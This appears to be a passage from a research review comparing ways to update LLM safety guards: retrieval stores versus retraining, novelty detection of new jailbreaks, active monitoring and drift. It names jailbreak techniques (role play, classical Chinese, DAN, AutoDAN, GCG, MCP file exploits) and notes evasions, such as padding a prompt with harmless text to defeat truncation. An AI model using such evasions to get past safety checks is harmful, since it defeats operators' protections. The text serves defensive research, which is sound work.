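Half of the training prompts were benign and read like ordinary requests, while the harmful half had been run through an attack program. A guard could separate the two by treating any disguise or alarming wording as a sign of harm. That would help explain the refusals on XSTest, where harmless prompts contain alarming words. It can't be the full explanation, because the trained Qwen3-8B also refused about a fifth of the benign HarmBench prompts, which resembled the benign half of its training data.

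The scores on withheld attacks cover only requests to chatbots. On harmful tasks for agents, Membrane's frozen store did no better against withheld attacks than a guard with no store, so comparing storage with training on those tasks might have favored training more strongly.

### Retraining a guard in commercial use

Sangfor's guard shows what training can do with more data and preparation. Ming and colleagues describe SESG, a system that retrains a guard with 1.7 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of the guards in Membrane's comparison.

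If the threat is a new technique, a language model derives rewriting rules from examples that staff supply. It then applies the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones. Most of the benign requests are ordinary, but 20–30% are close to the boundary of what the guard should block. The model may, for example, rewrite a benign question about physical danger in classical Chinese.

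If the threat is a new kind of harm, all the benign samples concern the same subject as the harmful ones. For gambling, harmful samples might explain how to size a bet, while benign ones discourage gambling or discuss it as a social problem. The guard therefore can't rely on words like "baccarat" to tell them apart.

The process then continues as follows:

1. Language models check each sample's label and format, and whether the batch covers the threat properly.
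2. The current guard judges every sample eight times. The system keeps all the samples that the guard ever gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. It keeps relatively more easy samples on the side, harmful or benign, that the guard already handles well.
3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the new samples and those kept from earlier rounds.
4. The new guard goes into service if its ordinary F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. A score below 90% on the new threat sends the process back to generating data. In the remaining cases, the guard gets a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts.

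Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. It failed twice on the fifteenth, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the samples are weak in such languages.

After six updates, the guard's F1 was 96–99% on the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, and 92–97% on three published attacks that used similar techniques but weren't in its training data. Its scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth.

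These benchmarks are only weak evidence about false refusals, because they report F1. On XSTest, the score rose from 79.7% to 82.7%. The full XSTest collection has 250 benign and 200 harmful prompts, so a guard could score 82.7% while refusing as many as a third of the benign ones, if it blocked every harmful one. Qwen3-8B's false refusal rate was 52.5% after training on the other five attacks and 26.9% after training for familiar attacks. The XSTest score rules out a rate as high as the first, but not one as high as the second.

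Better evidence comes from an experiment on two of the new threats, in which Ming and colleagues varied the samples used for training:

| Training samples | Gambling: harmful inputs caught | Gambling: false refusals | Role play: harmful inputs caught | Role play: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guard) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
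| Difficult samples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Sangfor's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

On role play, training reduced false refusals from two-thirds to less than 2%, and the trained model still caught almost all the harmful inputs. Training on the full set of samples worked about as well as training on Sangfor's selection. So the selection probably isn't the main reason for the low false refusal rate, though it does save training time.

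A plausible explanation is that the benign samples used the same disguises or subjects as the harmful ones. If so, the false refusals in Membrane's comparison may come more from a lack of such samples than from a general weakness of training. No experiment has tested this by training the same guard with and without them. Sangfor's guard also had far more data and retrained on earlier threats in every round, which may have prevented some of the damage.

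Another result from Ming and colleagues fits the explanation. AdaptiveGuard, fine-tuned with LoRA on the batches that Sangfor had generated for four of the threats, scored 83.7% on XSTest, slightly higher than Sangfor's guard. So a small update to the weights doesn't have to cause refusals on the scale seen in Membrane's comparison.

### Retrieval and training for agents

Agents face attacks that look like routine work. A request to add a login key to a system file may contain no alarming words, yet it can give an attacker access to the computer. Halloran (2026) tested defenses against such requests in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, in this case tools for reading and changing files.

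Halloran used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. For an attack, the preferred response was a refusal and the other used tools harmfully. For a benign request, the preferred response used the right tool and the other used the wrong one. Halloran also tested SafeDPO, a variant that takes safety labels into account.

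The retrieval method, RAG-Pref, stored the same pairs. For each request, it finds the most similar preferred responses and the most similar rejected ones, and adds both to the prompt with an instruction to follow the former and avoid the latter. The test used 115 attacks with ten answers to each. These are the average refusal rates:

| Protected model | No defense | DPO | SafeDPO | Retrieval | DPO and retrieval | SafeDPO and retrieval |
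|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| Average | 22% | 30% | 33% | 62% | 71% | 77% |

Retrieval beat both kinds of training on four of the five models. The exception was the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which may have had difficulty using examples in its prompt. Combining retrieval with SafeDPO raised that model's refusal rate from 15% to 88%, far above what either achieved alone. The two DeepSeek models gained little or nothing from training, with or without retrieval.

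*Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, a version of this work at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports an average gain of more than 3.7-fold for training with retrieval and 1.5-fold for training alone. Retrieval added no new information, because the store and the training used the same data. Halloran suggests that retrieval helps the model recall what it learned in training when it makes a decision.

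The attack examples were essential, because ordinary retrieval without the rejected responses made two of the models less likely to refuse attacks. The model needed examples of what to avoid as well as what to do, and the guard in Membrane's tests similarly needed stored lessons about both what to allow and what to block.

An average refusal rate can make an agent look safer than it is, since an attacker can try again. The earlier *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) also counted an attack as refused only if the model refused it in all ten tries. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B refused 23.8% of attacks without a defense, about a third with DPO, 73.4% with retrieval and 79.8% with both. With both, its average refusal rate was 97%, but about a fifth of the attacks succeeded at least once in ten tries.

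That paper also tested 171 benign requests, and every model still accepted nearly all of them under every defense. But these requests were probably easy to accept, because they were useful everyday tasks and weren't designed to resemble attacks.

The results don't show that retrieval is better than a trained guard. DPO changed the protected model, which has to do its normal work as well as recognize attacks, while a separate guard only has to recognize attacks. The same process also produced both the stored attacks and the test attacks, and Halloran doesn't test attackers who know what is in the store, leaving that to future work.

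### Time, reach and reversal

Stores are much quicker to update, but some of them make every query slower:

| Defense | Time to update | Cost per query | Reach of one update | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard's bank of examples | Under 10 seconds for the whole bank | 47 milliseconds | Mostly local: inputs near the new example | Delete the example |
| Membrane's store of lessons | A brief use of a language model | 12.9 seconds, or 2.3 without the retrieval critic | Local: queries that retrieve the lesson | Delete the lesson or restore its old text |
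| RAG-Pref | About 6 seconds for the whole store | About 29% more time than a DPO-trained model | Local: requests that retrieve the example | Delete the example |
| DPO | 13.3 hours | No added step | Global: all requests | Return to the earlier weights |
| Sangfor's trained guard | 16–24 hours | One run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Global: all inputs | Return to the previous version |

The update times for the stores include only computing time, and checking new entries by hand can take far longer. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a content moderation system that makes decisions by a vote among similar past cases. Twenty senior moderators labeled its first cases over five rounds. New cases from live use first go into a separate log, and a batch can join the library only if checks on a sample of its labels show at least 95% agreement. When policy changes, the operator can edit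 the labels of cases in the library without recomputing any embeddings.

A local update is safer when the operator isn't sure about a new entry, because a mistake affects fewer inputs. But in a small store, one entry can still affect many inputs. Membrane retrieves 15 lessons for each query, so if the store holds only 30, a new lesson could come up in a large share of searches.

Training updates the whole model, so it can help or harm performance on attacks the operator wasn't targeting. A corrective round of training after the role-play update to Sangfor's guard also raised its F1 on all four earlier threats. But it lowered the guard's score on attacks written in mathematical symbols, which it hadn't trained on yet, from 73.2% to 68.7%.

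Sangfor can withdraw a bad update by returning to the previous version. Each round starts from the base model, so nothing from the failed round carries over. Removing one older threat while keeping everything learned since is harder because it requires retraining without that threat's samples. In Membrane, the operator can delete a single lesson at any time, but revising a lesson overwrites the old text, so the operator can undo a bad revision only if they kept a copy.

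## Can distance from the store reveal a new attack?

An operator can't store a new attack or train on it until somebody notices it. The store might help people notice one, since an input unlike any stored example could be a new kind of attack. Distance from the store is useful for choosing which conversations people should review, but it is a poor reason to block an input, because most unusual inputs are harmless and some new attacks look ordinary.

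### Close to an attack, or far from everything

Most of the guards described so far measure how close an input is to a known attack. To notice a new attack, an operator needs to measure how far the input is from everything seen before, harmful or benign.

Picture the embeddings as places on a map. The stored attacks are all in one town, and ordinary requests are in another town 10 miles to the east. Five inputs arrive, at these invented distances:

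| Input | Miles to the nearest stored attack | Miles to the nearest stored example of either kind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reworded copy of a stored attack | 1 | 1 |
| Request for a soup recipe | 10 | 1 |
| Attack that uses an unfamiliar technique | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless question in classical Chinese | 9 | 9 |
| Question about how to size bets at baccarat | 10 | 1 |

An operator who stores only attacks has only the first column of distances. The soup recipe is farther from the stored attacks than the new attack is, so a rule that flags distant inputs would flag the recipe and nearly all ordinary traffic. Storing benign examples adds the second column. The recipe is then close to a stored example, while the new attack is far from all of them.

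Benign examples don't solve two other problems. The harmless question in classical Chinese is as far from every stored example as the new attack is, so distance can't separate them. If the operator forbids help with gambling, the guard should block the baccarat question, but that question is close to ordinary questions about card games.

The result also depends on which benign examples the operator collects. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a way to separate safe from harmful prompts by how a model's uncertainty changes as it processes them. The separation was clear when the safe prompts were routine requests, but weaker when they came from a set that includes sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story. A store of recipes and homework questions would likewise make a novelist's harmless request look more unusual than it is.

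### Sangfor's novelty score

Sangfor's guard is a trained classifier, but SESG, the system that retrains it, also uses the training data as a store. Ming and colleagues designed this part of SESG to find new content. It embeds each conversation and finds the 10 training items closest to it, whether harmful or benign. The novelty score is the average cosine distance to those items:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(1-\cos(e(x),e(t_i))\big)$$

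Here t₁ to t₁₀ are the 10 nearest training items. Cosine similarities that average 0.85 give a score of 0.15.

SESG scores every training item against the rest of the training data and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It recalculates the threshold after each update to the guard, so a harm that the guard has learned should no longer count as novel.

SESG then groups similar conversations above the threshold into clusters. Sangfor's staff review only clusters with at least 30 conversations, and decide whether each represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. If it is a new harm, SESG uses its conversations as examples for generating training data.

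Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable because the techniques vary too much. Staff collect new techniques from customer feedback, internal exercises, research papers and security forums.

### Ten thousand flags a day

Suppose a service handles a million ordinary conversations a day. If they resemble the training data, about 1% of them, or 10,000, will score above the threshold. Suppose the day's traffic also includes 300 attacks of a new kind and the score flags 60% of them, or 180. The share of flagged conversations that are attacks is then

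$$\frac{180}{180+10{,}000}\approx 1.8\%$$

A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 170 hours to get through one day's traffic. Catching all 300 attacks would raise the share only to 2.9%. Reducing false flags makes far more difference:

| Ordinary conversations flagged | False flags per day | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |
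| 0.1% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 180 | 64% |

The table is generous, because a threshold strict enough to remove so many false flags would also miss more attacks.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if the detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. At one in 1,000, about 98% are false, and Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring all alarms.

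Clustering the 10,180 flags in the example would reduce the reading. They could form at most 339 clusters of 30, and probably far fewer, because many unusual requests resemble nothing else that day. Reading five conversations from each cluster would mean reading at most about 1,700. If the 180 new attacks resemble one another, most would fall into a few clusters, where their number would make them easier to notice.

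But the minimum of 30 delays detection. If the score flags 60% of an attack's uses, the attack has to appear about 50 times before its cluster reaches staff. At 20%, that rises to about 150. Someone who needs only one harmful answer may never be noticed this way. Clustering also works better for new content than for new techniques, because gambling requests share a subject, while role-play attacks that aim at ten different harms may end up in ten different clusters.

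*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a statistical test of whether a whole batch of prompts differs from benign traffic, rather than judging each prompt separately. Such a test must work despite the same imbalance, since harmless prompts far outnumber the attacks in each batch.

### How AdaptiveGuard reached 96%

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging figure in *AdaptiveGuard*. They trained a small language model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and added a detector for jailbreaks unlike the model's training prompts. When the detector flags a prompt, the model trains on it.

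The detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of a group, relative to how widely the group spreads in that direction:

$$D_c=\Big[(h-m_c)^{\top}S^{-1}(h-m_c)\Big]^{1/2}$$

In this formula, h is the list of numbers the model produces for an input, m_c is the average list for class c (safe or unsafe), and S describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. An input 6 units from the average has a distance of 2 if the typical spread in that direction is 3, while an input 4 units away has a distance of 8 if the spread is 0.5. AdaptiveGuard measures an input's distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and flags the input if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

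This method doesn't need a store after training, because it keeps only the averages and the record of the spread. But it can misjudge a small group of harmless prompts that is far from both averages, even if the training data contained many examples of it. Those examples would be among the nearest neighbors used in Sangfor's score.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten attack methods, and 954 undisguised prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These two rates give an ordinary F1 of 96.1%.

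Going by the numbers, the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 undisguised prompts, or 3.5%, although only 1% of the training prompts were above the threshold. Sangfor's score could also flag more than the expected 1%, because customers' conversations may differ from the training data. At a rate of 3.5%, a million ordinary prompts would produce about 35,000 false flags. If there were 300 attacks among them, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, compared with 96.8% in a test where attacks outnumbered the other prompts.

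Several features of the test also made the jailbreaks easier to detect:

- **Visible disguises.** The attacks included coded text, translation into Zulu and well-known role-play templates, all of which look very different from an ordinary question.
- **Short training prompts.** Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts of under 100 characters, so length alone may have given some of the longer jailbreaks away.
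- **Practice on jailbreaks.** They also used 17,176 jailbreaks in training as examples of unusual input, and they don't describe any step to keep the ten test methods out of that collection.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that embedding distance can be almost perfectly accurate on simple handwritten jailbreaks such as DAN, one of the ten methods in Yang and colleagues' test. But when attackers adapt their prompts to the defense, jailbreaks and benign prompts become practically inseparable at any single layer of the model. The paper instead proposes tracking how a prompt's nearest benign neighbors change from layer to layer.

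Once AdaptiveGuard had examples of an attack, it reached its best detection rate after only 2 to 38 training steps, with a median of 2, and its F1 on undisguised prompts stayed at about 85%. However, Yang and colleagues trained it only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. In live use, most flagged prompts would be harmless, and training on them as attacks could teach the guard to refuse unusual users.

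### Harm that looks ordinary

Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats they studied in detail. The scores are ordinary F1 at the end of the test:

| Threat | Type | Did the detector flag anything? | AdaptiveGuard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Classical Chinese | new form | yes | 93.6% |
| Role play | new form | yes | 94.5% |
| Mathematical symbols | new form | yes | 92.5% |
| Gambling | new content | yes | 86.4% |
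| Dangerous safety advice | new content | no | 70.1% |
| False claims about territory | new content | no | 18.8% |

AdaptiveGuard never adapted to the last two threats, because its detector flagged nothing. One example of dangerous advice reads like an ordinary safety tip but tells the reader to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. One false territorial claim appears in a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing belongs to South Korea. The 70.1% for dangerous advice is below the 82% that a guard would score by blocking every input in that test.

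On each of the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the batch. Ming and colleagues let AdaptiveGuard train on the whole batch anyway, so its scores on these threats are probably better than if it had relied on its own detector. About half of each batch was benign, so the percentages are not detection rates for attacks. Where the detector flagged 60%, at least a sixth of the flagged samples must have been benign.

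Research on images helps explain how a detector can miss something new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to try to detect dogs. AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so its internal representations of the two overlapped. Similarly, training a guard to separate attacks from ordinary requests may not require it to learn what makes an exhaust fan dangerous during a gas leak.

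In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one set made detection worse on others. An operator can't choose the right features for an attack that nobody has seen. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also about vision models, likewise found that the method's accuracy varies widely with the representation it uses.

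Sangfor's score might do better on new content because it uses a general-purpose encoder that wasn't trained on attacks. Ming and colleagues expect requests about a harm missing from the training data to be far from that data in meaning. That seems plausible for gambling if the data contains nothing about betting. It is less plausible for the exhaust fan, since correct and dangerous advice about gas leaks use nearly all the same words. Ming and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the score, and Sangfor still learns of most such gaps from customers.

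### Trying the jailbreak on other requests

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, propose identifying new jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. Their method, active monitoring, relies on the fact that people often reuse the same jailbreak for many harmful requests. It has three steps:

1. **Filter by response.** The monitor considers a prompt only if the protected model's answer looks harmful to an automated moderation tool.
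2. **Separate the request.** A language model splits the prompt into a reusable template and the particular request inside it. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. **Try other requests.** The monitor puts ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each result to a small test model. Each request concerns a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

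Counting types of harm excludes some misleading cases. If the test model ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one, all ten answers contain the same type of harm, so the count is 1. If it refuses all ten requests, the count is 0. A count of five or more suggests the template works for many purposes.

Piet and colleagues compared active monitoring with a trained classifier that they retrained every week. On their dataset of jailbreaks and ordinary chats, each method wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts. They also tried two automated attack methods that weren't in the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG:

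| Jailbreaks | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attempts in the dataset | 81.5% | 99.8% |
| AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers | 51% | 10% |
| GCG prompts that produced harmful answers | 79% | 14% |

Active monitoring was worse on familiar attacks, partly because the first step discards failed attempts. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the dataset that produced a harmful answer. On the two unfamiliar attacks, it caught about five times as many successful jailbreaks as the classifier. Most of its misses on these attacks occurred because the language model couldn't separate the request from the nonsensical text they add.

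Within the dataset, 57% of the attacks that the classifier missed had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Combining the monitor's flags with the classifier's flags raised overall detection only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and false flags rose from 1% to 1.1%. So the monitor is mainly useful against attacks that the classifier doesn't recognize.

Active monitoring works from the model's answer, so it finds an attack only after the model has responded. It misses jailbreaks written for a single request, and it can flag a plainly worded harmful request that the model should have refused. New content is also a problem here, because a plain question about baccarat has no template to reuse and the moderation tool may not classify the answer as harmful. Piet and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

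A false flag rate of 1% again means 10,000 flags per million benign prompts. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts to possible threats, and doubt that it is accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically.

An operator could combine it with a novelty score. Suppose each method flags 1% of ordinary conversations and half of successful new attacks, and their errors are independent. Out of a million ordinary conversations and 300 successful new attacks, both methods would flag about 100 ordinary conversations and 75 attacks, and reviewers could read all 175. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, and neither paper tests this combination.

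### Review or block?

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for giving distance a larger role. Its guard learns only from safe text and treats any large deviation from it as a possible threat. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialized safety models. A version trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages, which suggests that a good representation can prevent some false positives on unfamiliar but harmless text.

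If a novelty score wrongly flagged only one ordinary conversation in 10,000, blocking the conversations it flags might be reasonable. A 40-fold improvement on another model doesn't show that a guard has reached that rate, because the guard's rate also depends on how many mistakes the other model made. Fewer false flags also wouldn't help catch harmful requests that resemble safe text, such as the one about the exhaust fan.

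At the 1% rate in the earlier example, blocking every flagged conversation would stop 180 attacks and refuse 10,000 harmless conversations, about 56 for each attack stopped. The system would also repeatedly refuse the same people, such as those who write in an uncommon language or do unusual work. If it only queues flagged conversations for review, a mistake takes up a reviewer's time, but the user still gets an answer.

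A system could also use distance to choose which inputs get a slower automatic check. Membrane takes about 13 seconds per query with its retrieval critic, which is too slow for every message to a chatbot. If it checked only the 1% of messages farthest from the store, the average delay would be about 0.13 seconds. Membrane would still have to recognize the attack, but a harmless user with an unusual question would usually have to wait instead of being refused.

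## What happens to a store as attacks, users and models change?

The entries in an attack store stay the same after they are saved, but attackers find new techniques, users ask about new subjects, prompts get longer, and the operator may replace the encoder that produces the embeddings. Adding entries helps only with new attacks. To handle the other changes, the operator has to set new thresholds, build a second bank of examples or re-embed the whole store. If the operator only adds entries, the system will probably refuse more and more harmless requests.

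### Ten months of jailbreaks

The best dated evidence on attacks is the dataset in *JailbreaksOverTime*, which Piet and colleagues also used to test active monitoring. It covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten for each day. They weighted about half the draws toward the templates with the most votes, to imitate casual users, and the rest toward those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. They then gave nearly every jailbreak in the dataset its own harmful request.

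Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Real attacks may well change faster, because the dataset leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request, and its simulated casual users keep returning to old favorites.

These figures show the size of the problem for a fixed guard, but not how well a store would handle it. Nobody seems to have published a test of a store on dated traffic. Membrane's streams come closest, but they replay benchmark prompts in random order, one attack method at a time. This dataset might also overstate how well a store works, because the 76 templates account for about three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and a single stored copy of each would probably match most of its later uses. Catching a template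 the first time it appeared would be harder.

### When a guard labels its own examples

Having people label every week's prompts would be very expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. Each week, the current classifier labels the new prompts, and the next version trains on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. People label only the first month. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at two false refusal rates:

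| Training | 1% false refusals | 0.1% false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training worked as well as human labeling because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A new jailbreak usually resembled earlier ones closely enough for the current version of the classifier to label it correctly, and training on it prepared the next version for slightly different jailbreaks.

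It worked much less well in several other tests:

- With only one week of human labels to start from, self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false refusal rate, slightly fewer than a classifier that was never retrained.
- With the same short start and a 0.3% false refusal rate, weekly self-training caught 97.3%. Retraining every two months caught 95.5%, the same as no retraining.
- When the classifier started from a full month but retrained on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it caught 97.8% at a 1% false refusal rate, compared with 99.8% when it used everything.

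Self-training also fails when an attack is entirely new, which is why the weekly classifier missed most of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts.

In a variant especially relevant to stores, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a final classification layer on its internal representations. Retrained with correct labels, this version caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at a 1% false refusal rate. Retrained with its own labels, it caught 95.6%, less than the 96.4% it caught without retraining. The lower rate was therefore due to errors in the labels rather than to the frozen representations.

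A store may become less reliable even if its encoder is fixed. If a kNN guard saves its own verdicts, an attack that gets through is stored as a benign example and counts as a benign vote when the guard classifies the next variant. Membrane's online store reduces this risk by having a second model review each verdict.

### A growing store with a fixed threshold

Benign traffic changes too, and the effect depends on the guard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, compares a small trained language model with a detector based on word frequencies. On text about code, the language model missed far more attacks but still flagged few benign inputs. The word-frequency detector kept catching attacks in code but flagged more benign legal text. An F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, so an operator who takes on a new kind of customer needs to measure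 the two rates separately on that customer's traffic.

Even if users stay the same, a growing store can refuse more of their requests. Suppose a guard blocks any input whose similarity to a stored attack is at least 0.80. A service receives 100,000 benign requests a day, and each stored attack is close enough to block one in 100,000 of them. If the entries match requests independently, the share of benign requests that a store of n attacks blocks is

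$$1-(1-0.00001)^n$$

| Stored attacks | Benign requests blocked per day | False refusal rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 995 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,516 | 9.5% |

The store blocks more benign requests as entries are added, even if every entry is sound and the threshold stays the same. Real attacks cluster, so several entries will often match the same request and the true rates would be lower. But to get back to 1% with 10,000 independent entries, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each entry blocked only one benign request in a million. Each entry would then catch fewer rewordings of its own attack.

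A change in users can have the same effect without any new entries. If a company that trains casino staff becomes a customer, many of its honest questions will be close to stored attacks about cheating at cards. After each batch of entries or each new customer, the operator could score a fresh sample of benign requests and reset the threshold so that the guard blocks only 1% of those requests. If the guard also uses benign examples, saving some of the wrongly blocked questions as examples would help.

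An operator also has to notice that something has changed. Correct labels rarely arrive while a guard is in use, so its accuracy can fall without any visible sign. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a guard's latest scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

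$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the earlier scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at x = 0.2 is 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a threshold.

The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in Leong's tests, after about 40 inputs on average when it compared 100 scores at a time. But most of those changes replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, an unusually obvious shift. On varied production traffic, the false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, not that the guard has become less accurate. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* proposes using such a signal to decide when to add a new group of attacks or recalibrate, while the guard continues to judge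 individual prompts.

### Long inputs and a bank of short examples

Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, which changed only the length of the inputs, provides the clearest evidence of a store failing after a change. The guard's bank contained 100 prompts of at most 256 tokens. Averaged over two models, the AUROC of its hidden-state vote fell from 0.74 on short inputs to 0.55 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens when detecting harmful content, and from 0.99 to 0.56 when testing whether a passage supports an answer.

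The whole guard did better on harmful content than its hidden states did alone. Its combined score fell only from about 0.78 to 0.72 because the vote on sentence embeddings held up well.

One of the three causes Ronchetti gives is that hidden states change systematically as a prompt gets longer. In the passage test with the Qwen model, the average short allowed prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the average allowed prompt in the bank, compared with 0.26 for the average long allowed prompt. Length alone therefore puts a long harmless prompt far from the short harmless ones.

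Another cause is that the sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. In the passage test, the question and answer come after the passage, so the encoder did not read them in any long input. The remaining cause is dilution, in which a guard can lose a single harmful sentence when it reduces thousands of tokens to one list of numbers.

To repair the guard, Ronchetti first added long examples to the bank, then tried a separate bank of 100 prompts longer than 512 tokens. Any input of more than 256 tokens went to this second bank. The next change was an encoder that can read up to 32,768 tokens. Finally, the guard scored each long prompt in windows of about 256 tokens and averaged the two highest scores. These are the AUROCs for harmful content in inputs of more than 1,000 tokens:

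| Version | Hidden states | Sentence embeddings | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One bank of short and long examples | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate banks and long-text encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| The same, with scoring by windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Separate banks gave the best combined score and left performance on short prompts unchanged. Mixing the examples in one bank lowered the combined score on short prompts, from 0.746 to 0.700 with the Gemma model. Windows improved results most for the hidden states and added little computation, because the model already computes a hidden state at every token as it processes the prompt.

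The encoder that could read the whole prompt did worse than the older one, which stopped at 256 tokens. Ronchetti attributes this to the older encoder cutting the stored examples and the inputs to the same length, which made them easier to compare. Truncation worked because the harmful subject ran throughout these prompts. An attacker could presumably defeat it by starting with 256 tokens of harmless text, so scoring by windows may be safer despite its lower combined AUROC.

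The repairs did little for long inputs in the passage test. Separate banks raised the hidden-state score only to 0.607, and splitting inputs into windows lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes at the end of the input, so hidden states from earlier windows can't reflect whether the passage supports it. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, however, a mixed bank raised the score from 0.710 to 0.853. Ronchetti didn't test a trained classifier, so the audit doesn't show whether stores handle longer inputs worse than trained guards.

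### Replacing the encoder

Embeddings can be meaningfully compared only if the same encoder produced them. Suppose the old encoder places a stored attack at (4, 3) and a new encoder places the same text at (−3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0, so a guard that compared new embeddings with old entries would treat a copy of the attack as unrelated. If the new encoder's embeddings have a different length, the guard can't compare them with the old ones at all. The operator therefore has to embed every entry again, which is possible only if the store has kept the original texts.

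Large search systems sometimes try to avoid re-embedding everything they store by using an adapter, a small trained function that translates new embeddings into the old encoder's space. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reported that adapters recovered 95–99% of the search results that full re-embedding would give. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adapters should be compared with keeping the old encoder. In one typical upgrade, the old encoder put 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one put 88.1%. An adapter would have to keep 94.7% of the new encoder's performance to match the old one, and the best adapter kept 64%. On all but one pair of encoders, every adapter did worse than the old encoder.

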